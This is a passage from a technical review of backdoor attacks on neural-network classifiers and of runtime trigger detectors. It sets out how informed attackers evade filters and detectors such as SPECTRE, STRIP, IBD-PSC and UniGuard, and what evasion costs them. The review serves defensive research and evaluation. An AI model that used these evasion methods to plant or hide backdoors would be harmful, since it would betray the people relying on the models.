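The attacker's best strategy uses a set of inputs for which the class contains every labelling. Suppose the set has 1,000 inputs, all equally likely, and $f$ labels each at random. The attacker flips the label of the trigger, which produces another random labelling, so the defender learns nothing from it and wins half the time. Here $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 1,000. If $\varepsilon$ must be smaller, the attacker can give 999 of the inputs a probability of $\varepsilon$ each and the last input the remaining probability. The defender then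 has to guess only when one of the 999 comes up.

For a VC dimension of 1,000, these two arguments give the following limits:

| Share of inputs on which $f^*$ may differ | Voting defence wins at least | No defence can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50%, by guessing | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50%, by guessing | 50% |

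### Defenders with limited computing time

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, so it is impractical for realistic problems. But the defender can replace it with any fast learning method that works for the class. A class is therefore efficiently defendable if it is efficiently learnable, meaning that some method can learn any of its functions from random examples in polynomial time. The defence still works only for a sufficiently small $\varepsilon$.

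Defending can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies one yes-or-no test to the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and a tree has 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 20, meaning after 20 tests, with probability $1/2^{20}$, about one in a million. The chance that the input reaches one of the leaves at depth 20 or more is therefore at most about 0.1%.

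If two trees disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every other input that reaches the same pair of leaves. If $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-40}$, the depths of those two leaves must add up to at least 40, so at least one leaf is at depth 20 or more. That deep leaf almost never belongs to the original tree, because the original tree was fixed before the trigger was chosen at random. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more, without learning anything or looking at any examples.

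No such shortcut exists for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can represent anything a computer can calculate in a reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues prove that this class isn't efficiently defendable if two cryptographic tools exist. One is a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to give every input a bit that looks random to anyone without the key. The other is an obfuscator, which rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient method can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

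The attacker's $f$ is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. The backdoored $f^*$ contains a "punctured" key, which gives the correct bit for every input except $x^*$, and a fixed wrong bit for $x^*$. A third program with the punctured key and the correct bit for $x^*$ would behave exactly like $f$, so the obfuscator makes those two indistinguishable. The third program differs from $f^*$ only in the fixed bit, and someone with just the punctured key can't tell which value of that bit is correct. An efficient defender therefore can't distinguish $f$ from $f^*$ meaningfully better than by guessing, even when given the trigger.

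A defender with unlimited computation would win this game nearly every time, because $\varepsilon$ is only one in $2^n$ for inputs of $n$ bits. The information needed to detect the trigger is present, but a defender with limited computation can't extract it in a reasonable time. Whether much shallower circuits are efficiently defendable is an open question.

### From the game to real networks

The voting defence's guarantee is far too weak to be useful for a real network. The VC dimension of a class of functions is at most the number of bits needed to specify one of them, which is 32 million for networks with a million 32-bit weights. With that bound, the defence guarantees 98.5% confidence only if the backdoored network differs from the original on no more than about one clean input in 32 billion. The loss of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy in *BadNets* implies far more disagreement than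 that.

However, real attackers won't necessarily win. The attack that sets the upper limit needs an original function with random labels, whereas a model that reads signs has to label them correctly. The attack also needs a distribution of inputs that suits the attacker, who in practice has little influence over what signs look like.

In the game, the trigger is a random photograph, but a real attacker can choose a trigger, such as a yellow Post-it. This helps the attacker because the defender's predictions have no guarantee on unusual inputs. But an unusual trigger may be easier to notice, and it has to work on many photographs, while the game requires a backdoor for only one.

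If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the circuit theorem rules out a fast detector that works for every possible model. A successful detector must therefore depend on something about how real networks arise, as BaDExpert depends on backdoors surviving a little training with wrong labels. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated circuit like the one in the proof, but an attacker who supplies a finished model doesn't have to use ordinary training. Knowing how the model was made would help. In the proof's example, a defender with the original key could compute the correct bit for any input and catch the trigger immediately.

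## How trigger detectors have fared against informed attackers

The theory allows for a trigger detector that works on real networks, as long as it relies on something an attacker can't easily change. Only experiments can show which detectors meet that condition. One assumption, latent separability, has been tested thoroughly.

### Filters that rely on latent separability

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested four defences that filter training data: Spectral Signature, Activation Clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE. Each defence trains a network on the suspect data, looks for a separate group among the network's representations of a class, and deletes that group. The attacker could add poisoned images to the data but had no control over training.

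On CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabelled images per attack, the filters removed these shares of them:

| Filter | Six ordinary attacks | Two attacks designed against separability |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signature | 54% to 98% | 10% to 13% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 0% to 7% |

SPECTRE gives the clearest comparison, because the other three were already weak against some of the ordinary attacks. After SPECTRE cleaned the data and the defender retrained the network, the ordinary triggers worked at most 7.7% of the time, while the two new ones worked 69.0% and 94.8% of the time.

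The other datasets support the result less consistently. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SPECTRE removed every poisoned image from the two ordinary attacks and none from the two new ones, but Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none from any of the four. On traffic signs, SPECTRE removed no poisoned images from three of the four ordinary attacks, so its failure against the new ones is only weak evidence that their design helped them evade it.

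The new attacks greatly reduced the difference between poisoned and clean images but didn't eliminate it. Qi and colleagues could still see it when they used the true list of poisoned images to find the best boundary between the two groups. The attacks also became considerably easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150. They note that attackers who control the training have made the two groups indistinguishable.

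This is strong evidence against a common assumption, but it doesn't test runtime detectors. These filters examine the images that the attacker planted for training, while a runtime detector examines inputs that arrive later, which may carry a different version of the trigger. Qi and colleagues tried STRIP, which blends an input with clean images, in both roles against one of their attacks. It removed 21.3% of the poisoned images as a training-set filter and flagged 99.9% of the triggered images as a runtime detector. STRIP probably did better at runtime because the attacker used a more conspicuous trigger then, to make the attack reliable.

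### An outside attempt to evade STRIP

The attacker can respond by choosing a less conspicuous trigger. Qi and colleagues tried four triggers on one CIFAR-10 attack, with STRIP set to flag 10% of clean images:

| Trigger | Attack success rate | Share flagged by STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| Second | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| Third | 59.7% | 35.0% |
| Weakest | 25.6% | 5.3% |

STRIP does not miss most of the triggered images until the attack's success rate falls from 97.5% with the strongest trigger to 59.7% with the third. The third trigger is still a much better choice for an attacker who expects STRIP, because the attacker needs images that both fool the model and pass the detector. With the strongest trigger, at most 1% of images do both, since STRIP flags the rest. With the third, STRIP flags 35.0%, so at least 59.7% − 35.0% = 24.7% do both, even if every flagged image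 would have fooled the model.

STRIP also usually missed an ordinary trigger in these tests, so informed attackers do not account for all of its poor record. When the trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image, STRIP flagged 14.3% of triggered images and 10% of clean ones, which is barely better than flagging images at random.

### How often designers test against informed attackers

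Abad and colleagues counted how many of the 183 papers in their review considered an adaptive attacker, meaning one who designs the attack with the defence in mind. About 58% did. The share was about 55% at artificial-intelligence conferences, which supplied 133 of the papers, and 67% at security conferences, which supplied 48. (The other two papers were older defences that later work often uses for comparison.)

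They claim in their introduction that defences are "almost never" tested against such attackers, which is hard to reconcile with their own count. Some of the discrepancy may come from the quality of the tests, because the count records whether a paper considered an adaptive attacker, regardless of how much effort went into the attack. It also covers designers' evaluations of their own defences, so it can't show how many defences survived an attempt by someone who wanted to break them.

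The experiments are usually narrow in other ways. Most papers use three datasets, one to three types of model and one to five targeted attacks. The newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. Designers of trigger detectors have followed Carlini and Wagner's advice to test on more than handwritten digits, but most go no further than CIFAR-10, the most common dataset. Only about 20% of the papers use the full ImageNet benchmark, which has 1,000 classes.

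Abad and colleagues also repeated the same *BadNets* attack ten times on CIFAR-100 and found that its success rate varied a lot between runs for more than half of the defences. An informed attack that fails in a single run may therefore have failed by chance.

### Five runtime detectors

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces TRIM, the newest detector in the table below, for defenders who can see only a model's predictions. TRIM divides an image into regions, repaints them one at a time, and treats a region as suspicious if repainting it changes the predicted label.

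| Detector | What the designers assumed about the attacker | What they reported | Tests by other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Can make the trigger work on certain classes only | STRIP appears ineffective | Qi and colleagues: weaker triggers often got through |
| BaDExpert | Knows the detector and can change the trigger after training | AUROC of 0.870, with a trigger that worked 73.5% of the time | Abad and colleagues: standard attacks only |
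| IBD-PSC | Knows the whole detector and controls training | AUROC of at least 0.819 | Feng and colleagues: near chance, with triggers not aimed at IBD-PSC |
| Xian and colleagues' method | No limit for the false positive guarantee; 14 attacks in the experiments | Large gains over earlier methods, including against adaptive attacks | Unknown |
| TRIM | Poisons the training data; no knowledge of TRIM | Attack success of at most 16.3% in the main experiments | Unknown; the paper appeared in September 2026 |

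Researchers also use "adaptive" for attacks aimed at somebody else's defence. Hou and colleagues, who designed IBD-PSC, tested it on one of the two attacks that had defeated the separability filters. IBD-PSC had an AUROC of 0.999 on this attack, compared with 0.941 for SCALE-UP and 0.858 for STRIP. An attack that evades one kind of defence therefore doesn't necessarily evade another, but these results don't show how well a detector would work against an attack designed to evade it.

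The gains reported by Xian and colleagues are also hard to interpret. Against advanced adaptive attacks, they report an AUROC up to 300% higher than that of the best earlier defence. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, a 300% increase means the earlier defence scored at most 0.25 in that case, well below chance. A detector could therefore beat it by a wide margin without being especially reliable.

TRIM was tested against attackers who didn't know it existed. It did worst against triggers that vary with the input, which still worked 16.3% of the time after TRIM repainted the suspicious regions, compared with 98.1% without a defence. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also point out that if an image contains two triggers and the first alone determines the label, repainting the second changes nothing, so TRIM may miss the second. In their test with two triggers, the attack success rate fell to 3.5%, but they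 say this doesn't guarantee anything about other combinations.

### The attacks on IBD-PSC

Hou and colleagues tested their detector, IBD-PSC, against a more powerful attacker than the other designers did. IBD-PSC amplifies some of a network's layers and flags inputs whose predicted label stays the same. In the first attack, the attacker trained the network so that clean images would also keep their labels under amplification, which should stop the detector from telling them apart from triggered ones.

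The attack mostly failed to evade IBD-PSC. Across three kinds of trigger and four versions of the attack, 11 of the detector's 12 AUROCs were between 0.93 and 1.00. The exception was 0.819, for a trigger that slightly warps the image. But that version of the attack put the least weight on evasion, and its trigger worked only 81.3% of the time. Many of the triggered images that IBD-PSC missed may have been ones where the trigger had failed.

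Hou and colleagues attribute IBD-PSC's resistance to informed attackers to the way it selects layers to amplify separately for each network. It started with the last ten layers on an ordinary backdoored network, but with the last 15 on a network trained to resist amplification, which included layers that the attack had not affected.

That explanation also suggests a stronger attack. An attacker who knows the whole detector can anticipate that it will look for other layers, and prepare for several choices of layer instead of one. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector also fell short, so one failed attack on IBD-PSC is weak evidence that the next will fail.

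In a second attack, the attacker trained the network to lose confidence on triggered images under amplification. The detector's AUROC was still at least 0.874 on every usable network. When the attacker strengthened this training, two of the three networks became nearly useless, with accuracies on clean images of 10.1% and 46.3%. Other variants either lowered clean accuracy by more than 30 percentage points or prevented the network from learning the backdoor. These results fit the theorem that large enough activations make the network assign any input to the attacker's target class, although real networks may not satisfy its assumptions.

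Feng and colleagues' near-chance result is a reason to be cautious about all these figures, because a detector can withstand an attack its designers tested it against and fail on one they hadn't thought of.

BaDExpert also did worse when Abad and colleagues tested it than in its designers' tests. With BaDExpert running on CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate was still 66.8% with 0.5% of the training data poisoned, and 98.7% with 20% poisoned. With SCALE-UP, the corresponding rates were 48.6% and 84.3%. These were standard attacks, so the results don't measure how well the detectors resist evasion. Abad and colleagues used each detector's default settings on every dataset, which they concede probably made some defences look worse than they are.

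### Are the costs of evasion large?

Evading detection can make the trigger less reliable or the model less accurate, and some attacks also require the attacker to control training.

Evading the separability filters reduced the attack's success rate modestly. On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues evaded SPECTRE completely with a success rate of 74.1% instead of 89.0%. With patch triggers, the success rate fell by about one percentage point. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed in either case. Attackers did less well on other datasets. On the ImageNet subset, success fell from 93.1% to 60.8% for a blended trigger and from 98.3% to 85.7% for a patch.

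A lower success rate matters less to an attacker who can try many times. Someone who wants a car to misread any one of a dozen stop signs can accept a trigger that works 60% of the time, but avoiding every alarm is harder. If STRIP has a 35% chance of flagging each triggered image, independently of the others, the chance of getting five past it without an alarm is $0.65^5$, or about 12%. But at a false positive rate of 10%, five clean images would cause at least one alarm 41% of the time, so the operator may well have stopped paying attention to alarms.

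The attacks on IBD-PSC reduced accuracy on clean images more. In the first attack, it was between 77.5% and 90.6%, compared with 94.4% for a network without a backdoor. A buyer might attribute a loss of four percentage points to mediocre training, but anyone who compared the model with others on the same benchmark would probably notice a loss of 17 points.

Needing control of training is an obstacle for an attacker who can only slip images into somebody else's dataset. In runtime detection, though, the attacker has usually trained the model and published it for download, and so already has that control. Results for attackers who can only poison data therefore understate the threat to a defender who has downloaded a finished model.

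All of these figures are upper limits on what an attacker must give up to evade detection. Each comes from the best attack the experimenters found, and an attacker with a better one might give up less. The limits are probably least informative where designers attacked their own detectors, because designers have little reason to keep trying after their first attack fails.

### A false positive guarantee that survives the attack

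Xian and colleagues prove a limit on a detector's false positive rate that holds even against an informed attacker, because the proof uses only clean inputs.

Let $F(\tau)$ be the probability that a clean input scores at or below $\tau$, and let $F_n(\tau)$ be the share of the $n$ reference inputs that do. A standard result in statistics, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, says that with probability at least $1-\delta$ these differ nowhere by more than

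$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the safety margin in the threshold described earlier. If the defender chooses $\tau$ so that $F_n(\tau) = 1 - \alpha + m$, the true false positive rate is

$$1 - F(\tau) \le 1 - F_n(\tau) + m = \alpha.$$

This argument does not involve triggers. The attacker may have trained the network and so determined every input's score, but the defender uses that same network to score both the reference inputs and later clean ones, so any manipulation of the scores affects both sets equally.

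The argument assumes that the attacker finishes the model without knowing which reference inputs the defender will use. An attacker who had those images could train the network to give them unusually low scores. The threshold would then be too low, and clean images would set off far more alarms than the guarantee allows. The guarantee also doesn't cover images that someone has altered to cause an alarm, because they are no longer clean.

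The detection rate has no such protection. If the attacker gives triggered inputs the same distribution of scores as clean ones, a defender who allows a 5% false positive rate catches at most 5% of triggered inputs. If all triggered inputs score well within the normal range, the detector catches none. Xian and colleagues also derive the rule with the highest detection rate for a given false positive rate, but only under what they call classical learning scenarios, which an informed attacker doesn't have to follow.

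Contaminated reference data can also ruin detection without raising the false positive rate. With 1,000 reference inputs, an $\alpha$ of 5% and a $\delta$ of 5%, only seven reference inputs may score above the threshold. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 are triggered images that a person checking them missed, and that all 20 score higher than every clean image. The threshold then equals the 13th lowest of those 20 scores. On average, about 60% of later triggered inputs will score below it and pass, while almost no clean input raises an alarm, so the detector would seem to the operator to be working well.

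Without this sort of calibration, false positive rates can vary a lot between datasets. Hou and colleagues use the same IBD-PSC threshold for every dataset. On models without a backdoor, it flagged 2% to 3% of clean CIFAR-10 images, 6% to 7% of traffic signs, and less than 0.4% of images from an ImageNet subset. With enough clean images, they could calibrate the threshold for each dataset. TRIM is convenient because it needs no clean data, but a defender without clean data has nothing to calibrate it with.

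The guarantee on false positives doesn't give trigger detectors an advantage over adversarial-example detectors, because a defender can set the threshold of either kind on clean data. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on ten adversarial-example detectors lowered the detection rate, which nobody can guarantee for trigger detectors either, without changing how often those detectors flagged unaltered images.

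### How closely the record matches

Several defences relied on latent separability, a property that ordinary backdoor attacks happened to have but that largely disappeared once attackers designed attacks to remove it. This closely resembles what happened with adversarial-example detection. On CIFAR-10, the attackers gave up little by removing the property, and they didn't need to control the training. A runtime detector that relies only on triggered representations looking unusual is likely to be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

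Attackers have also evaded STRIP, but less decisively. Its designers acknowledged one way around it, and other researchers found a second, which made the attack noticeably less reliable. Adversarial-example detectors were easier to evade on CIFAR-10, where Carlini and Wagner defeated every detector they tested with changes that people couldn't see.

There is too little evidence on BaDExpert and IBD-PSC to support a comparison. Both withstood informed attacks fairly well, but their own designers ran those attacks, and adversarial-example detectors also often looked strong when their designers tested them. Other researchers' poor results came from attacks that weren't aimed at either detector, so they raise doubts about how well the detectors generalise but don't measure how easily an attacker could evade them. There is no informed attack on TRIM to assess yet.

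I still expect most of these detectors to fail, given how earlier detectors fared. But an attacker who has to keep a backdoor reliable, preserve the model's accuracy and evade the detector has more requirements to meet than one who only alters pixels, and the IBD-PSC experiments suggest that evasion can sometimes require sacrificing reliability or accuracy. A fair test would give the detector to outsiders who control the training, let them revise their attack after each failure, and repeat the process on several networks.

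## Detectors tested on more than one kind of input

Most designers test a detector only on the kind of input they built it for. When Fu and colleagues evaluated their own detector, UniGuard, they also tested two others on kinds of input those detectors weren't built for, setting each to flag 1% of clean images. NIC, built for adversarial examples, caught 38% of images with a *BadNets* patch. TED, built for triggers, caught 51.5% of adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters an image in a single step.

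These low figures are a little surprising, because both detectors look for a path through the layers that doesn't fit the final label, and both kinds of input should produce such a path.

### NIC and TED outside their own problems

NIC's poor result on triggers probably has more to do with the version tested than with the triggers themselves. Fu and colleagues couldn't get the original code to run, so they wrote their own version, which also did badly on most adversarial examples. The table compares that version's detection rates with those of UniGuard and ContraNet, which detects adversarial examples by reconstructing an image and checking whether the result still shows the same thing. The percentages in the headings are the false positive rates the experimenters set in advance.

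| Attack | NIC (5%) | ContraNet (5%) | UniGuard (5%) | UniGuard (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34.9% | 72.1% | 98.3% | 97.1% |
| PGD, many small steps | 96.3% | 98.4% | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| JSMA, changes few pixels | 10.2% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| DeepFool | 39.9% | 46.5% | 98.3% | 97.5% |
| Boundary, uses only the model's answers | 3.5% | 52.7% | 98.6% | 96.4% |

With 5% false positives allowed, NIC caught less than 5% of the boundary attack's images, which is worse than flagging images at random. It did better on *BadNets* triggers with only 1% false positives allowed than on three of these five attacks with 5%. NIC's designers normally allowed 10%, which may explain part of the gap.

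Jin and colleagues had found that a detector much like NIC separated patch triggers from clean images with AUROCs of 0.949 to 0.999. The two results may not conflict, because a detector with a high AUROC can still catch few triggers at a 1% false positive rate. But together they make it hard to conclude that this type of detector can't find triggers.

The experimenters ran TED from its published code. TED did nearly as well as UniGuard on three of five triggers, but caught only 55.7% of images with ISSBA's hidden patterns and 49.2% of those with a faint Hello Kitty picture. Allowing 5% false positives raised these figures only to 59.7% and 52.0%. TED's 51.5% on FGSM is therefore close to its results on two of the triggers it was built to catch. In these tests, its detection rate varied as much from one trigger to another as it did between triggers and adversarial examples.

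### How UniGuard works

UniGuard, which doesn't use the predicted label, flags an input if its path through the layers is too unlike those of clean inputs. For a network called ResNet18 and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

1. Record the output of every convolutional layer. The first has $64 \times 32 \times 32 = 65{,}536$ numbers and the last has $512 \times 4 \times 4 = 8{,}192$.
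2. Reduce each layer's output to 400 numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar inputs close together. The path is now a sequence of 18 lists of equal length.
3. Feed the lists in order to an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. It compresses the whole sequence into 60 numbers, $z$. During training, a second LSTM tries to rebuild the sequence from $z$, so $z$ has to retain the main features of the path.
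4. Apply a Fourier transform to $z$, which describes a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Call the result $s$.
5. Pass $s$ to a network $g$, which has learned to map clean inputs into as small a sphere as possible, with centre $c$ and radius $R$. Flag the input if it lands outside, that is, if $\lVert g(s) - c \rVert > R$.

The last step uses Deep SVDD, a one-class method that needs only clean inputs. The defender sets the boundary so that a chosen share of these inputs falls outside it.

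Removing the LSTM reduced the share of triggered images the detector caught at a 1% setting from 99.0% to 1.8%, barely more than random flagging would catch. The trigger in this test, SSDT, works on only one source class and varies from image to image.

The Fourier transform is harder to justify. The layers form a sequence, but the 60 numbers in $z$ have no natural order, so it isn't clear what a frequency would mean. Without the transform, the detection rate stayed at 99.1%, but the observed false positive rate rose from about 1% to 4%.

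UniGuard works without using every layer of the network. With five evenly spaced layers, it caught 99.3% of the triggered images, with a false positive rate of 3.8%. Using every second layer lowered that rate to 1.6%. With only 100 clean reference images, the detection rate stayed at 99% or above, but the false positive rate reached 4.0%, although it was set to 1%.

### What UniGuard caught

At the 1% setting, UniGuard caught between 98.7% and 99.4% of images with each of five triggers. On a clean model, it caught at least 96.4% of the adversarial examples from each of seven attacks, with an observed false positive rate of 0.85%. On five backdoored models, it caught at least 96.0% from each of those attacks. Detecting both triggers and adversarial examples matters because, if the defender watches only for triggers, an attacker who has planted a backdoor can instead compute an adversarial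 example against the same model.

Fu and colleagues counted only adversarial examples that fooled the model. Because the boundary attack is so slow, they tried it on only 200 images. It succeeded on 144, so each missed image lowers the detection rate for that attack by 0.7 percentage points.

UniGuard performed similarly on other kinds of data. It caught 99.5% of recordings with a cough as the trigger and 97.9% of film reviews with the word "do" added at the front. Since it doesn't need a label, it also works on a network that estimates age from a photograph. A white square made that network estimate everyone's age as about 50, and UniGuard caught 99.95% of the images with the square.

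None of these tests included OOD inputs, so UniGuard's results cover two of the three problems.

### UniGuard against informed attackers

In the test with triggers, the attacker trained the network and had access to UniGuard's encoder. They added a training penalty for any distance between $z$ for a triggered image and $z$ for its clean original, so that a triggered stop sign would follow the path of an ordinary stop sign but still be classified as "speed limit". The penalty lowered accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point and hardly affected the trigger's success rate. UniGuard, set to a target false positive rate of 5%, caught 89.35% of the triggered images, with an observed false positive rate of 8.33%.

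That detection rate is hard to reconcile with the attack's description. Every step after the encoder uses only $z$, so if a triggered image and its original had the same $z$, UniGuard would give both the same score and flag the triggered images about 8% of the time. The attacker required the two values of $z$ to be less than 0.000012 apart, yet UniGuard flagged nearly 90% of the triggered images. Perhaps the attacker achieved this distance on training images but not on new ones, or the values of $z$ are packed so closely together that 0.000012 isn't small. In either case, the attack didn't make the paths match closely enough to evade UniGuard, but a better attack might.

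An attacker could also train the network to reduce UniGuard's final score directly, instead of the distance between two encodings. The triggered image's encoding doesn't have to be close to the original's, because any point inside the sphere will pass.

The rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 8.33% is also a problem. It might have happened because an encoder fitted to one network may describe paths less well after further training has changed that network. Xian and colleagues' method of setting a threshold would limit false positives, since it uses fresh clean inputs and the finished model.

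When the attacker had to train a substitute encoder, UniGuard caught slightly more (91.42%), with 7.87% false positives. The substitute differed from the original encoder only in the length of $z$.

When Fu and colleagues added a similar requirement to the search for adversarial examples, the share of images the attacker could alter to fool the model fell from 85% to 16%. In the test with JSMA, UniGuard caught 87.25% of the images that fooled the model, with a false positive rate of 7.56%. Out of 2,000 original images, about 320 would fool the model and about 41 (2%) would also pass the detector. This is a substantial obstacle for an attacker who needs a particular image to work, but a much smaller one for an attacker who can try many.

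### Are the results plausible?

Tramèr's check asks how robust a classifier would be if somebody built it from a detector with the claimed results. UniGuard's designers give a limit of 8/255 per pixel value for three attacks, FGSM, PGD and a relative of PGD called BIM. At the 1% setting on the clean model, the detector missed at most 2.9% of the images from these attacks and wrongly flagged 0.85% of clean ones. A deeper CIFAR-10 network in the same experiments had an accuracy of 94.55%. If the clean ResNet18 was about as accurate, the implied robust accuracy is at least

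$$100\% - 5.5\% - 0.9\% - 2.9\% \approx 91\%.$$

With unlimited computing time, the theorem would turn this into a classifier with a robust accuracy of 91% at 4/255. The best classifier on Tramèr's list reached 79%. Classifiers may have improved since 2022, but it would be remarkable if an ordinary network with an added detector did so much better. The detector's figure probably holds for three standard attacks but not for every possible change of up to 8/255.

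The check can't show whether UniGuard withstands its informed attack, because that test used JSMA, which limits the number of changed pixels, and the UniGuard paper doesn't report how large the changes were.

### Earlier detectors for more than one problem

In 2020, Jin and colleagues tested four detectors on both adversarial examples and backdoor triggers, and described how to check for both with one of them, model mutation. Fu and colleagues later presented UniGuard as the first unified runtime detector for both, which is a generous description given the earlier work.

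Work on detecting both OOD inputs and adversarial examples began even earlier, in 2018, with Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis score. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) criticise the improvised design of earlier detectors. They propose a general procedure with interchangeable parts, which applies statistical tests to the representations at different layers and needs no examples of unwanted inputs. They report good results on both problems compared with five other detectors, and include an attack designed with knowledge of the internal representations.

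Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, consider noisy inputs as well as out-of-distribution and adversarial ones. They start from the premise that a network's output is meaningless for an input from outside its training distribution. This premise fits a photo of a cow given to a traffic-sign classifier better than it fits an adversarial example such as a stop sign with a faint pattern added, which still has a correct label.

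Another detector for adversarial examples and triggers, NoiSec, appeared in a first version in June 2024, about a year before UniGuard.

### NoiSec

The idea behind NoiSec is to remove the stop sign from the photograph and examine what is left. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Noise Speak*, train an autoencoder $A$, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to remove random noise from clean images. Ideally it rebuilds the sign without the faint pattern or the Post-it. The detector subtracts the rebuilt image from the input:

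$$\hat{\eta} = x - A(x)$$

It then gives this remainder to the suspect classifier as if it were an image, and compares the representation just before the last layer with those produced by remainders from clean images. Random noise should produce only weak activations. An adversarial pattern should produce strong ones because the attacker computed it to affect this network, and a trigger should too because the network learned to respond to it.

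Shahriar and colleagues compared each adversarial example with a harmless image containing the same amount of noise, which they made by scrambling the attacker's pattern and adding it to the original image. A detector that responds only to noise can't separate the two. On CIFAR-10, the uncertainty and density test of Feinman and colleagues, for which its designers reported an AUROC of 0.86, scored between 0.49 and 0.61 when the attacker had access to the model.

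NoiSec did much better, with an average AUROC of 0.932 over six datasets and five attacks. When the attacker computed the perturbation on another network, the average was 0.875, but the AUROC was only 0.70 for a universal perturbation on traffic signs and 0.67 for PGD on chest X-rays. Each result is based on only 100 adversarial examples.

For triggers, they used only CIFAR-10. The AUROCs were:

| Trigger | NoiSec | IBD-PSC | SCALE-UP |
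|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Label-consistent (poisoned images keep their correct labels) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| WaNet, a slight warp | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

NoiSec was best on two of the three. But the network with the *BadNets* patch classified only 76.8% of clean images correctly, so a buyer would probably have rejected it. The label-consistent trigger worked 78% of the time.

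Shahriar and colleagues also describe a test of NoiSec against an adaptive attacker, who could make the alteration stronger or weaker. NoiSec's AUROC was mostly above 0.90 once the alteration was strong enough to fool the model reasonably often. However, the attacker's search did not use the detector's score, so the test does not cover an attacker who exploits knowledge of NoiSec. Such an attacker could look for a pattern that the autoencoder reproduces in the rebuilt image, so that little of it remains after the subtraction.

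Unlike most detectors, NoiSec is also meant to flag an attempted attack when the model still gives the right answer, for instance because a camera blurred the pattern. Such an image isn't an adversarial example under the usual definition, which requires the model to get it wrong. An alarm would still be useful as an early warning, but an operator who discards every flagged input would lose some correct answers.

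### An OOD detector tried on triggers

Mirzaei and Mathis built their detector, AROS, to withstand attacks on OOD detection, and tested it on backdoor triggers as a side experiment. AROS starts with a network trained on altered images with correct labels. It fits a normal distribution to the network's representations of each class, then draws points from the unlikely outer regions of each distribution as artificial OOD examples, which avoids having to collect real ones.

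The next part treats a representation as a moving point. A learned function specifies the direction and speed of the point at each position $z$:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z)$$

Training encourages points to settle at stable resting places, with separate ones for normal and OOD inputs. A resting place is stable if points that start near it stay near it. An attacker who slightly shifts where a point starts should therefore have little effect on where it settles.

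This also makes the detector less sensitive to harmless changes. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, adding random noise to both lowered AROS's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.84. The eight other detectors in that test fell to between 0.55 and 0.60. On unaltered images, several of the others scored higher than AROS. Training AROS on one graphics processor took about 30 hours for CIFAR-10 and 430 for ImageNet.

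For the experiment on triggers, clean images counted as normal and triggered images as OOD. Mirzaei and Mathis don't name the measure in the results, but the numbers are presumably AUROCs, as in most of their experiments:

| Trigger | Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | AROS | 0.803 | 0.675 | 0.728 |
| | STRIP | 0.792 | 0.860 | 0.871 |
| WaNet | AROS | 0.627 | 0.589 | 0.544 |
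| | STRIP | 0.395 | 0.485 | 0.356 |
| Different pattern in each image | AROS | 0.572 | 0.726 | 0.660 |
| | STRIP | 0.364 | 0.685 | 0.641 |

AROS beat STRIP in seven of the nine comparisons, but the AROS paper's description of this as strong performance seems too favourable. AROS was only slightly better than chance at detecting WaNet on traffic signs, and STRIP was below chance in four cases. On the simple patch, where STRIP works well, AROS was far behind STRIP on two of the three datasets.

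Mirzaei and Mathis point out that a trigger changes an image's pixels but not its subject, whereas typical OOD inputs show a different subject. The design of AROS may make triggered images even harder to detect. AROS is trained to give an image and a slightly altered copy nearly the same score, so it should tend to score a stop sign that WaNet has warped slightly as normal.

### The same image can require opposite answers

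Robust OOD detection and adversarial example detection are partly incompatible tasks. In the tests of AROS, the attacker changes each pixel of a normal image by up to 8/255 to make it look OOD, and the detector succeeds if it still treats the image as normal. In the tests of UniGuard, the attacker makes changes of up to the same size to get a wrong label, and the detector succeeds if it flags the image.

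Suppose the faint pattern on a stop sign has both effects. If the detector passes the image, the attempt to make a real sign look foreign has failed, but the car reads "speed limit". If the detector raises an alarm, it has caught an adversarial example, but the attacker has also made the car discard a real stop sign. A score that depends only on whether the picture shows a traffic sign can't determine which result is right. The designer has to decide whether altered signs should pass, which depends on whether the classifier can still read them correctly.

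### No test is best against everything

Even without this conflict, the best test for one kind of input is usually not the best for another. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of some measurement for clean inputs and $q(x)$ its probability for unwanted ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, says that the highest detection rate for a given false positive rate comes from flagging the measurements where

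$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

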